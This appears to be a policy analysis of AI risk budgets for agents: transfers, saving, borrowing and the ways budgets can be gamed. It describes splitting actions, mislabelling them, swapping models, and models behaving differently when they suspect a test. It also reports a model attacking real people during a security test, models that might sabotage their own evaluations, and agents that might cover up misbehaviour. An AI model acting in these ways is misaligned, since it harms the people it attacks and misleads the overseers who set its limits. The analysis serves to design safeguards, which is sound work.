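Caps on holdings limit how much damage one faulty or hijacked agent can do, without anyone needing to know which agent is riskier. In the purchasing simulation, limiting each agent to 5 percent of the budget cut the amount a colluding group could move from $459,000 to $200,000. A cap can also stop an agent from saving up for one very harmful action. In Chen's database test, where deleting a table took about 6,400 units, neither of two agents with 3,250 units each could have deleted it unless one had bought the other's share. Caps give less protection against a flaw that many agents share,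 so the company should also cap the total held by agents that run the same model.

Someone outside the deal can also approve transfers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when an agent can't judge whether another is trustworthy, an outside checker should approve any permissions it passes on. They would also give sub-agents only the permissions needed for their part of the task and limit the value of transactions by agents with a poor record. Likewise, buying risk budget shouldn't give an agent new permissions. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds shouldn't gain the right to delete data by buying budget from a database agent.

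Checking every transfer would be slow, and many don't need it. Software can automatically approve small transfers between agents that run the same model with the same tools and safeguards for the same company, because their charges are probably wrong by about the same factor. Transfers to a different model, kind of work or company need closer checking, because the buyer's charges may be much less accurate than the seller's.

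## Saving or borrowing an AI risk budget over time

If a company's AI agents use up their risk budget on Monday, the company has to decide what they may do on Tuesday. In emissions trading, nobody suggests returning the allowances used for last year's emissions, because those emissions have already done harm. But most risky actions by AI agents turn out to do no harm, so the company may be tempted to treat the budget used on those actions as unspent.

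### Does surviving a risk restore the budget?

One commenter on *Risk Contracts*, the forum post that proposes giving each person a permitted chance of destroying the world, argued that a person's budget is restored once a risk has passed without harm. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of dying. On Thursday that risk counts against the budget, but by Saturday the driver is safely home and the whole budget is available again. The post's author disagreed, arguing that an action uses up budget in proportion to the share of possible futures it ruins, even if the actual future isn't one of them.

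The commenter's other example was the game of Russian roulette described earlier, in which the player spins the six chambers before each of seven pulls.

| Pull | Chance of dying if the player is alive to take it | Chance of dying on it, judged before the first pull | Running total of the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 percent | 16.7 percent | 16.7 percent |
| 2 | 16.7 percent | 13.9 percent | 30.6 percent |
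| 3 | 16.7 percent | 11.6 percent | 42.1 percent |
| 7 | 16.7 percent | 5.6 percent | 72.1 percent |

The second column adds up to 7/6 over all seven pulls because each entry is calculated as if the player were certain to reach that pull. The third column accounts for the chance that the player is already dead.

The commenter is right that a player who has survived six pulls faces a risk of one in six on the seventh, whatever happened before. But someone deciding in advance how many pulls to allow has to count the risk of all of them, including those that will turn out to be harmless. A limit of 40 percent allows two pulls, but if it resets after every pull the player survives, it never stops the game.

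The author has the stronger argument here, because a budget is a plan made in advance. The commenter also doubted that anyone needs a budget, since people can weigh the benefit of each action against its risk. The author replied that this fails when many people decide separately. Each might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world for a huge personal gain, and if 1,000 people did so independently, the chance of destruction would be 63 percent.

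A budget can still refill, as long as the regulator plans for the number of refills. For example, a regulator willing to accept a 1 percent chance of some disaster over 20 years can issue 0.05 percent each year. The table shows what happens over ten years if agents always use all of a 0.1 percent budget and their risks are independent.

| Budget refills | Chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|
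| Every year | 1.0 percent |
| Every month | 11.3 percent |
| Every day | 97.4 percent |

### When a harmless outcome should count

For ordinary financial losses, there are good reasons to return some of the budget. If a purchasing agent cancels an order and the supplier refunds everything, the company no longer has anything at risk. The software Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose would then return the amount charged to the budget. Their simulation left refunds out, so it probably made the budget look more restrictive than it would be in practice.

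Returning the charge for an order that was risky but happened to turn out well is different, because the budget would then limit only the risk outstanding at any moment. With a budget of $250,000 and orders that settle within an hour, agents could take on $2 million of risk in an eight-hour day. A company that mainly wants to avoid running out of cash might accept this, but it would be a poor way to limit the risk of disasters.

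Bornstein and Bedi mention a related idea, in which an AI company pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. That works for harms that appear quickly. If an agent leaks a password, though, a thief might not use it until long after the company has its deposit back.

A record of harmless actions can also show that the original charge was too high. Suppose an inspector thinks an agent's risk per action is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. After 1,000 harmless actions, the chance that the lower figure is right rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the estimated risk per action falls by almost half. The company should then charge less for future actions, so the remaining budget covers more of them, but it has no reason to restore the budget the agent has already used.

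The refill could also depend on safety work instead of a fixed schedule. Under Pachocki's proposal for common limits, as Kaplan describes it, AI companies would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. A risk budget could similarly refill only after an agent's safeguards pass an inspection. This would tie new risk to better safety but put a lot of pressure on the inspectors.

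### Four ways to refill a budget

If the budget refills over time, the simplest rule is a hard reset, which cancels any unused budget at the end of each period and issues a new one. A rolling window limits the total charges in any 24-hour period. Carry-over lets agents save unused budget, usually up to a ceiling. An expiry rule also lets them save it, but each unit lapses after a set time.

In this example, an agent receives 100 units every midnight, does nothing for 30 days and then spends as much as it can. The table includes unlimited saving for comparison.

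| Rule | Balance after 30 idle days | Most it can spend in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reset at midnight | 100 | 200 |
| Rolling 24-hour window | 100 | 100 |
| Carry-over with a ceiling of 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Expiry after three days | 300 | 400 |
| Unlimited carry-over | 3,000 | 3,100 |

The hard reset allows 200 units because the agent can spend 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after. A rolling window prevents this, but the software has to record the time of every charge, and an agent that spends everything at noon must wait until noon the next day.

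The ceiling and the expiry rule give the same balance every day if the agent always spends its oldest units first. They differ once agents can transfer budget. An agent at its ceiling could avoid losing units by passing them to an agent below its ceiling, but under the expiry rule a transferred unit would still expire on its original date.

For agents that might all react to the same event, a rolling window is probably the best default, because it is the only one of these rules that limits the risk in any 24-hour period to one day's budget. A little carry-over makes sense where the workload is uneven, as in a payments department that is busy at the end of each month.

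### A slow attack across several periods

A short budget window limits sudden bursts, but an attacker can stay under the limit each day and continue for weeks. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in their simulated company of 50 purchasing agents, using an attack spread over three budget periods. When the budget reset at the start of each period, 72 percent of the attack got through.

They also tried a single limit of $375,000 for the whole stretch, which is 1.5 times the company's $250,000 tolerance. It either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

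The study's other figures suggest why this is difficult. Routine purchases typically used about 85 percent of each period's budget, so three periods of ordinary work would need roughly $640,000. That work would reach a $375,000 limit during the second period. Three full resets allow $750,000, so a long-term limit that leaves room for ordinary work could be at most about 15 percent lower than that.

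If a budget counts only the size of purchases, a patient attacker looks the same as a busy department. A company could do better with separate long-term limits for each supplier or type of transaction, where ordinary use may be far enough below an attacker's spending for a limit to separate them. It would still need short-term limits as well, because a long-term limit alone would let agents use up months of budget in an afternoon.

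### Why saved risk can be worse than saved tons

American utilities could have used up their saved sulphur allowances only as fast as their boilers could burn coal. An AI agent has no comparable limit on how quickly it could use up a saved risk budget, and it may be able to start more agents to use it up faster.

If agents in the purchasing simulation saved the unused 15 percent of their $250,000 daily budget, they would have $750,000 saved after 20 days. Together with that day's budget, this would give them $1 million to use when a supplier's price spike made them all want to buy. With the study's usual charges and losses, using all of it would lose the company about $480,000 on average, nearly twice what it was willing to lose in a day. The agents would probably use most of it, because without a shared budget their purchases on such a day would have needed about $1.25 million.

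In emissions markets, a rising allowance price also discourages owners from using all their saved allowances at once, because they could sell them instead. This company would have no such restraint, since a purchasing agent that can't sell its saved risk budget gives up no money by using it.

Saving can also let an agent take a single, very damaging action that would exceed its daily budget. In the database test described earlier, deleting a table used about 6,400 units. An agent given 1,000 units a day could never delete the table if its budget reset daily, but with unlimited carry-over it could after a week.

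### Compute permits that become more powerful

A saved compute permit allows more effective compute as training methods improve, whereas a saved sulphur allowance still covers one ton. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a permit saved for two years allows 6 × 6 = 36 times as much effective compute.

Capability rises only with the logarithm of compute, so the resulting model would not be 36 times as capable. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from test scores, two years of better methods add about 0.6 points with no extra compute. Saving the permit would therefore be worth slightly more than the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which was about 0.56 points.

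The yearly gain is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found anything from none to 50-fold, depending on which family of models they used to calibrate it. Their central estimate was ninefold when they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones. A Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), estimated a 16- to 60-fold gain from models released in 2023–25, compared with about threefold in an older study.

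| Yearly gain | Effect of a permit saved for one year | Effect of a permit saved for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 times | 9 times |
| 6-fold | 6 times | 36 times |
| 9-fold | 9 times | 81 times |
| 16-fold | 16 times | 256 times |
| 60-fold | 60 times | 3,600 times |

The highest figures measure how efficiently a later model can match an earlier one's capabilities, so they may not apply to a company training the most advanced model. But even a threefold gain would make saved permits a problem.

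Saved permits would also undermine the steep yearly cuts in the cap that a regulator would need to keep capability constant. If the regulator issues 100 permits in the first year and divides that number by six each year, it issues only about 3 in the third. A developer that saved the first year's 100 could then do a training run far larger than the third year's cap allows.

Combining several years' permits in one run might add to the effect, because some training methods help large runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by only 10 percent in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but fourfold in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>.

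A regulator could discount old permits to offset improvements in methods. If it assumed that methods improve sixfold a year, a permit saved for two years would cover only 1/36 of its original compute. But if methods actually improved 16-fold a year, the discounted permit would still allow about seven times as much effective compute as when it was issued. If they improved threefold a year, it would allow only a quarter as much.

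Letting permits expire would be simpler. Christoph proposes capping compute within a given period, and a regulator could make each permit expire at the end of its period. Competition gives developers a reason to use their permits promptly, but a developer planning one very large run might save them anyway. Staggered expiry dates would avoid a rush to use every permit in the same week.

### Hardware that builds up under a slowdown agreement

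A similar problem can arise even if nobody saves a permit. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence, governments pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres. Davidson points out in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then breaks down, somebody could use all that hardware to make AI improve itself.

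The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make this process about five times faster. On that estimate,

speed-up after 100-fold growth = 5<sup>2</sup> = 25

speed-up after 10,000-fold growth = 5<sup>4</sup> = 625

An intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. Banned software would build up as well. Companies in the scenario publish their new methods, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once.

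These speeds are probably too high. In the comments on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that some research involves waiting. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more compute won't produce it on the first day. Researchers might also learn enough about controlling AI in the extra years to make a later, faster explosion less dangerous than an early one.

Davidson nevertheless leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more data centres if that seemed safer, but they would struggle to get rid of valuable ones already built. The disadvantage is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Larger models may also be safer than smaller, more efficient ones if their reasoning is easier for people to read.

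A risk budget's yearly limit may look firm while companies' capacity to break it grows. A regulator who caps only what companies do each year should also track how much they could do in a week if they stopped complying.

### Borrowing from tomorrow's budget

If an agent takes twice its daily risk budget today and no risk tomorrow, the chance of a disaster over the two days is about the same as if it had kept to its budget. In that narrow sense, risk can be borrowed and repaid. But later caution can't make up for a disaster that has already happened. Some emissions programmes require borrowers to repay more than they borrowed. A similar rule for AI risk would lower the planned total, but it would have the same limitation.

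Borrowing also brings risks forward to a time when people know less about them. If a new check next month would halve the chance that an action causes harm, taking the action now is twice as risky as waiting.

Still, an agent may have urgent work, such as fixing a security hole, on a day when other agents have used up the budget. In the purchasing simulation, the price spike used up the shared budget, and ordinary purchases stopped until the next period.

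Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested approved exceptions as a remedy. An outside authority could approve up to 50 extra actions per period, which the software charged to a separate account without changing the ordinary budget. This restored work after the spike to 93 percent and added $75,000 of recorded exposure, or 30 percent of the company's limit.

That is a good result for a small number of approvals, but the study's measure of overspending includes only losses that nobody approved, so it omits the exceptions. A company could therefore approve enough exceptions to exceed $250,000 and still show no breach. The agents also never repay an exception, so each one raises the total.

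The table compares ways to handle an urgent job that needs 30 units when an agent has already planned to use its full 100 units on each of two days.

| Method | Day 1 | Day 2 | Two-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the job and drop 30 units of other work | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Borrow and repay one for one | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Borrow and repay 1.1 for one | 130 | 67 | 197 |
| Approve an exception | 130 | 100 | 230 |
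| Hold back 30 units each day for emergencies | 100 | 70 | 170 |

Holding back an emergency reserve allows the urgent job to be done on time without exceeding the limit on either day. It also means 30 units less ordinary work each day, and the saving on the second day disappears if there is another emergency. This is the safest choice for risks that could end in catastrophe, because the regulator never has to go above the cap.

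For losses that a company can recover from, approved exceptions are more practical, provided they have their own limit. If the company can bear a loss of $250,000 and wants to allow $75,000 of exceptions, it should set the ordinary budget at $175,000. Exceptions should also be hard enough to get that managers don't start treating them as part of the ordinary budget.

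## How AI risk budgets could be gamed

Gaming an AI risk budget requires making an action look less risky than it is. The company operating the agents may do this to get more work from the same budget, and an outsider who has taken control of an agent may do it to get a theft past the checks. An agent may also do it without anyone wanting it to, if its training rewarded finishing tasks and a misleading request helps it finish one. This worry is realistic because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do.

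### Splitting one action into many

Suppose a refund agent uses no budget for the first $100 of a refund and half of any amount above that. A $400 refund then uses $150 of budget. If the software counts each payment separately, the agent can split the refund into four payments of $100 and use no budget.

Chen's no-splitting theorem gives a rule that prevents this. The software keeps a running total for the account and charges each action for the difference it makes:

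charge = F(total after the action) − F(total before it)

Here F(x) is the charge for a total of x, which in this example is half of whatever exceeds $100.

| Refund | Total before | Total after | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Second $100 | $100 | $200 | $50 |
| Third $100 | $200 | $300 | $50 |
| Fourth $100 | $300 | $400 | $50 |

The four charges add up to $150, the same as the charge for a single refund of $400, because F(100), F(200) and F(300) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. That leaves only F(400) − F(0). The same cancellation happens for any formula F and any way of splitting the action.

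The theorem assumes that harm depends only on the running total, which isn't true of the database and its backup in the earlier example. If the charges ignore the order of actions, an operator can lower them by choosing the order carefully.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested splitting in their simulated company, where an attacker broke up a $1.5 million transfer into payments below the $50,000 limit. When each payment was checked separately, the whole sum went through, and losses reached 3.9 times what the company was willing to lose. When the payments drew on a shared budget, only $459,000 got through, however finely the attacker split the transfer. Each dollar paid used 52 cents of the $250,000 budget, which therefore covered about $481,000 of payments. The budget didn't distinguish thefts from purchases, so the attacker could still take nearly all of that amount.

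With the 5 percent limit per agent described earlier, the amount fell to $200,000. Such a limit helps most against an attacker who controls only a few accounts, since 20 accounts at 5 percent each could use up the whole budget. The company's overall limit still held when 40 agents colluded.

### Re-routing through separate accounts

The no-splitting theorem covers only a single account, and a new account starts from zero. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends $1,000 of refunds through ten accounts, $100 through each. Every account stays within its free $100, so the total charge is zero. The accounts could belong to subsidiaries or to other agents acting for the company, or be new sessions of the same agent.

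Chen's remedy is to add up all the accounts under common control and charge for the total. In the example, the charge is half the total, so the company pays $500 however it divides the refunds. This is hard on honest users, because a single $100 refund that used to be free now costs $50. Exempting the company's first $100 across all its accounts would be gentler and would reduce the charge to $450.

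This remedy assumes that someone can tell who controls each account. A company can do this for its own agents because its software opens the accounts. A regulator would have to trace ownership across many firms, as insurers and tax offices do using related-party rules. Even then, a determined operator could avoid detection by operating through a firm with no visible connection to it. Lax registries have caused problems in the European carbon market.

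A designer can avoid part of the problem by making re-routing unprofitable. If new accounts come with no budget of their own and every dollar of risk carries the same charge, including the first, an operator pays the same total whether it uses one account or ten. But small actions are then no longer free, and the rate can't rise as an operator's total risk grows.

### False labels

Many budgets deduct less for actions that people can undo. In the purchasing simulation, where some transfers were refundable and others final, a budget that distinguished between them allowed 1.8 times as much business as one that deducted the full value of every transfer. But the smaller deduction also gives an attacker a reason to label a final transfer refundable. When colluding agents did this, they moved about $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the company's limit in 77 percent of runs.

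In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, a trusted registry labels each action, rather than the agent. It works out the label from which tool the agent is using and what the request would do, and later checks it against the receipt. If the registry doesn't recognise an action, it applies the largest charge among the types that fit. Chen proposes the same for ambiguous requests. If a request could mean either a refund that needs a $200 reserve or a customer email that needs $400, the software sets aside $400.

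These rules will sometimes overcharge, but that is safer than undercharging. When charges in the simulation were half what they should have been, at 26 cents per dollar, losses exceeded the $250,000 limit in 32 percent of runs while the accounts showed nothing wrong. The average loss is 25 cents per dollar, so spending the whole budget at that charge loses about $240,000 on average, and a little bad luck pushes the loss over the limit. Charges four times too high let only 5 percent of the proposed business go ahead, which a manager would notice the same day.

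A registry also shifts the temptation to game the budget to whoever writes the registry. A company that describes its own tools can make them sound safer than they are, so someone else should compare the descriptions with the losses that follow.

Agents' own accounts of their actions need similar caution. Rein (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat agents' transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record them as carefully as any other security system. Rein adds that current models still seem bad at hiding what they do. The records are therefore useful evidence for now, but a risk budget shouldn't assume they will remain so.

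### Blocking other agents

An attacker who can't steal anything may still want to stop a company's work. The software sets budget aside before each action, so an agent that keeps reserving budget and never acts can leave none for other agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest making reservations expire and limiting how much any one account can hold.

However, a reservation can safely expire only if the software has confirmed that the action hasn't started. Releasing it too soon has the same effect as the mistaken refunds described earlier.

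### Failed requests that look safe

An AI agent acts by sending structured requests to other software, and a request in the wrong format fails. A risk budget might count that failure as safe behaviour and deduct nothing for it, because no money moved and no data disappeared. Chen points out that this can make an unreliable model look careful. The model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid requests in all six runs of a pilot. In a larger test it did so about 36 percent of the time, while three other models had no such failures.

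To see whether a company would gain, Chen compares the average result per request:

result = (1 − f) × (V − charge) − f × C

Here f is the share of requests that fail, V is the value of a successful one, and C is the company's loss from a failure. The average charge in Chen's tests was about 7,131 units. If V is 1,350 and C is 500, the company loses 5,781 units per request with a model that never fails and only 500 with one that always fails. It therefore prefers the broken model unless it pays an extra fee of about 5,281 units for each failure. A regulator who doesn't know V or C can set the fee equal to the average charge, which is enough as long as the company values success and dislikes failure.

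This incentive is weaker than it looks, because both results are losses and the company would do better to switch the agent off. More generally, failing pays only when the charge exceeds V + C, and then the company would do better by not attempting the action. The charge was also about five times the average loss from a harmful action, which makes the honest model look unusually expensive.

The effect on the agent's record seems more serious. If a company or regulator lowers charges for agents that have done no harm, a model that often fails will get a discount without showing any judgement. Leaving failed requests out of the safety record would prevent this, and a modest fee for each one would still give companies a reason to fix the failures.

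### Declaring one model and running another

If safer models pay lower charges, a company can declare a safe model and run a cheaper, riskier one. Chen's contract offers a menu in which each model has its own charge. The company declares its choice at the start, and any later change of model counts as a new declaration. At the end, the insurer compares how often the agent failed or attempted something destructive with what it would expect from the declared model, and imposes a penalty if they don't match. To remove the gain from lying, the contract needs

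penalty ≥ gain from misreporting ÷ chance of detection

In Chen's example, the reliable model pays 50 percent on $1,000 of refunds and the unreliable one pays 70 percent, so lying saves the unreliable model $200. If the insurer detects the lie 30 percent of the time, the penalty has to be at least $667 to deter it, and if the lie is undetectable, no penalty is large enough.

Detection becomes very hard when the declared model and the one actually run differ only in how often they cause rare disasters. Suppose a company declares a model with a 1 in a million chance of serious harm per action but runs one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. After 1,000 actions, there is only about a 1 percent chance that any harm has occurred that could reveal the switch. To deter this, the penalty would have to be about $20,000 if the company saved $200, and $100 million if it saved $1 million, which is more than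 many companies could pay.

The insurer or regulator then has to check directly which model is running. If that isn't possible, it can remove the discount and charge everyone as if they were using the riskier model. That protects the limit but removes a reason to choose the safer model.

### Choosing the evidence

Under Chen's proposal, someone has to set the charges by trying out sample actions, and a company that picks the samples can lower its charge by picking easy ones. If 90 percent of an agent's refunds lose $10 on average and the other 10 percent lose $200, the true average is $29, but a company that submits only the ordinary refunds gets a charge of $10. Chen suggests that the contract fix in advance a separate set of test cases that the company can't choose.

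European companies similarly gained from high emissions figures, but the first verified reports revealed the surplus within 16 months of the start of trading. An AI developer gains from a low estimate of risk, and no one will be able to correct its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with a meter reading.

### Models that suspect a test

Even an honest developer may get a misleading rating, because a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend).

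In the worst case, a model's ability to recognize tests would make its rating almost meaningless. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of real tasks but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 percent of tests, the tests will show harm in only 0.04 percent of cases, and a charge based on them will be 25 times too low.

There is less evidence about whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested than about whether they have one. Anthropic's auditors found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts they examined, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company hardly estimates whether such awareness made the model behave better or worse,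 or by how much.

When a model behaves better in tests, the cause could be better training or awareness of the test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

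Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. A risk budget could go further and let test results raise a charge but never lower it. A model might behave well because it recognised the test, but bad behaviour at least shows that the model is capable of it.

Models may also be able to tamper with the tests themselves. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that tested them. It presents sabotage as a risk, not as something that has happened. The obvious precaution is to keep a model away from any system that determines how much it counts against the risk budget.

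### Can a developer's rating carry a price?

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most companies do, so its reports are a fair test of what a regulator could use today. The company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims nobody intended, from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A budget would need numbers instead of these labels. If a regulator decided that "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, this change of rating would multiply the charge against the company's budget by ten.

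Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the new rating on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

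The review also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, though it removed nothing. None of this suggests that Anthropic manipulated its rating. But if a lower rating were worth money, a reviewer who sees only what the developer wrote would have little chance of catching manipulation.

A second rating shows why thresholds are difficult to use. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one measure. The private version also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. If a budget doubled the charge at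 a speed-up of two, a 1.5 percent increase in this estimate would double the charge. If the charge rose gradually, a company would gain much less from such a small change in the estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much better access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that it wouldn't help other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions mean a rival or a buyer of risk budget couldn't check the rating.

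In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that auditing such ratings is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. Auditing does seem premature if the ratings must be precise enough to set a price. Current ratings can support a coarse decision, such as requiring stronger safeguards before a company runs more agents, but they can't show that one developer's unit of risk equals another's.

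A regulator that has to use risk estimates despite their flaws can count missing evidence against the developer, as the Acid Rain Program did with power plants' missing emissions readings. Developers could still keep information from the public, but withholding evidence from the regulator would increase the amount deducted from their risk budget.

### What transfers and saving add

Splitting, false labels and misleading tests can defeat any risk budget, even one with a fixed daily limit for a single agent. Transfers and saving matter most when a company has more budget than it needs. Suppose a company receives 100 units a day and its agents take 40 actions, each with a true charge of 2 units. It has 20 units to spare, or 60 if it gets the charge for each action down to 1 unit. The table shows the extra risk those spare units allow.

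| What happens to spare units | Extra risk with the correct charge | Extra risk with the low charge |
|---|---|---|
| They lapse each night | 0 | 0 |
| The company sells one day's units to a buyer with correct charges | 20 | 60 |
| The company saves them for ten days, then uses them itself | 200 | 1,200 |

When spare units lapse, this company gains nothing from the low charge. When it can sell them, total risk that day reaches 140 units, even though the company's limit is 100. Saving is worse in this example because the company builds up 600 units and then uses them at half the correct charge. The penalty for misreporting a model would also have to rise, because the gain from misreporting would include the value of the spare units.

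Transfers also make failed requests more tempting. A company otherwise gains little from an agent that does nothing, but with transfers it could collect budget for an agent that mostly fails and sell what a working agent would have used. A regulator can prevent this by letting companies sell only budget they have given up through a change the regulator can verify, such as withdrawing an agent's permission to delete data.

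Transfers change re-routing in a different way, by letting an owner combine the budgets of many small accounts in one. Any limit on holdings therefore has to apply to the total held by all accounts under common control, counted after transfers.

Saving also makes an agent more valuable to a thief. If saving had raised the purchasing agents' balance to $1 million, an attacker who gained control of them could move about $1.9 million before the software stopped the payments, four times as much as if they held only a single day's budget.

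Transfers and saving can make a mistake last longer, though they don't make a model more likely to recognise a test or a developer better at measuring its risks. If unused budget lapses every night, the regulator can correct a charge and start afresh the next day. If companies have saved or sold that budget, the regulator has to either honour units that should never have existed or cancel them along with units that careful companies saved honestly.
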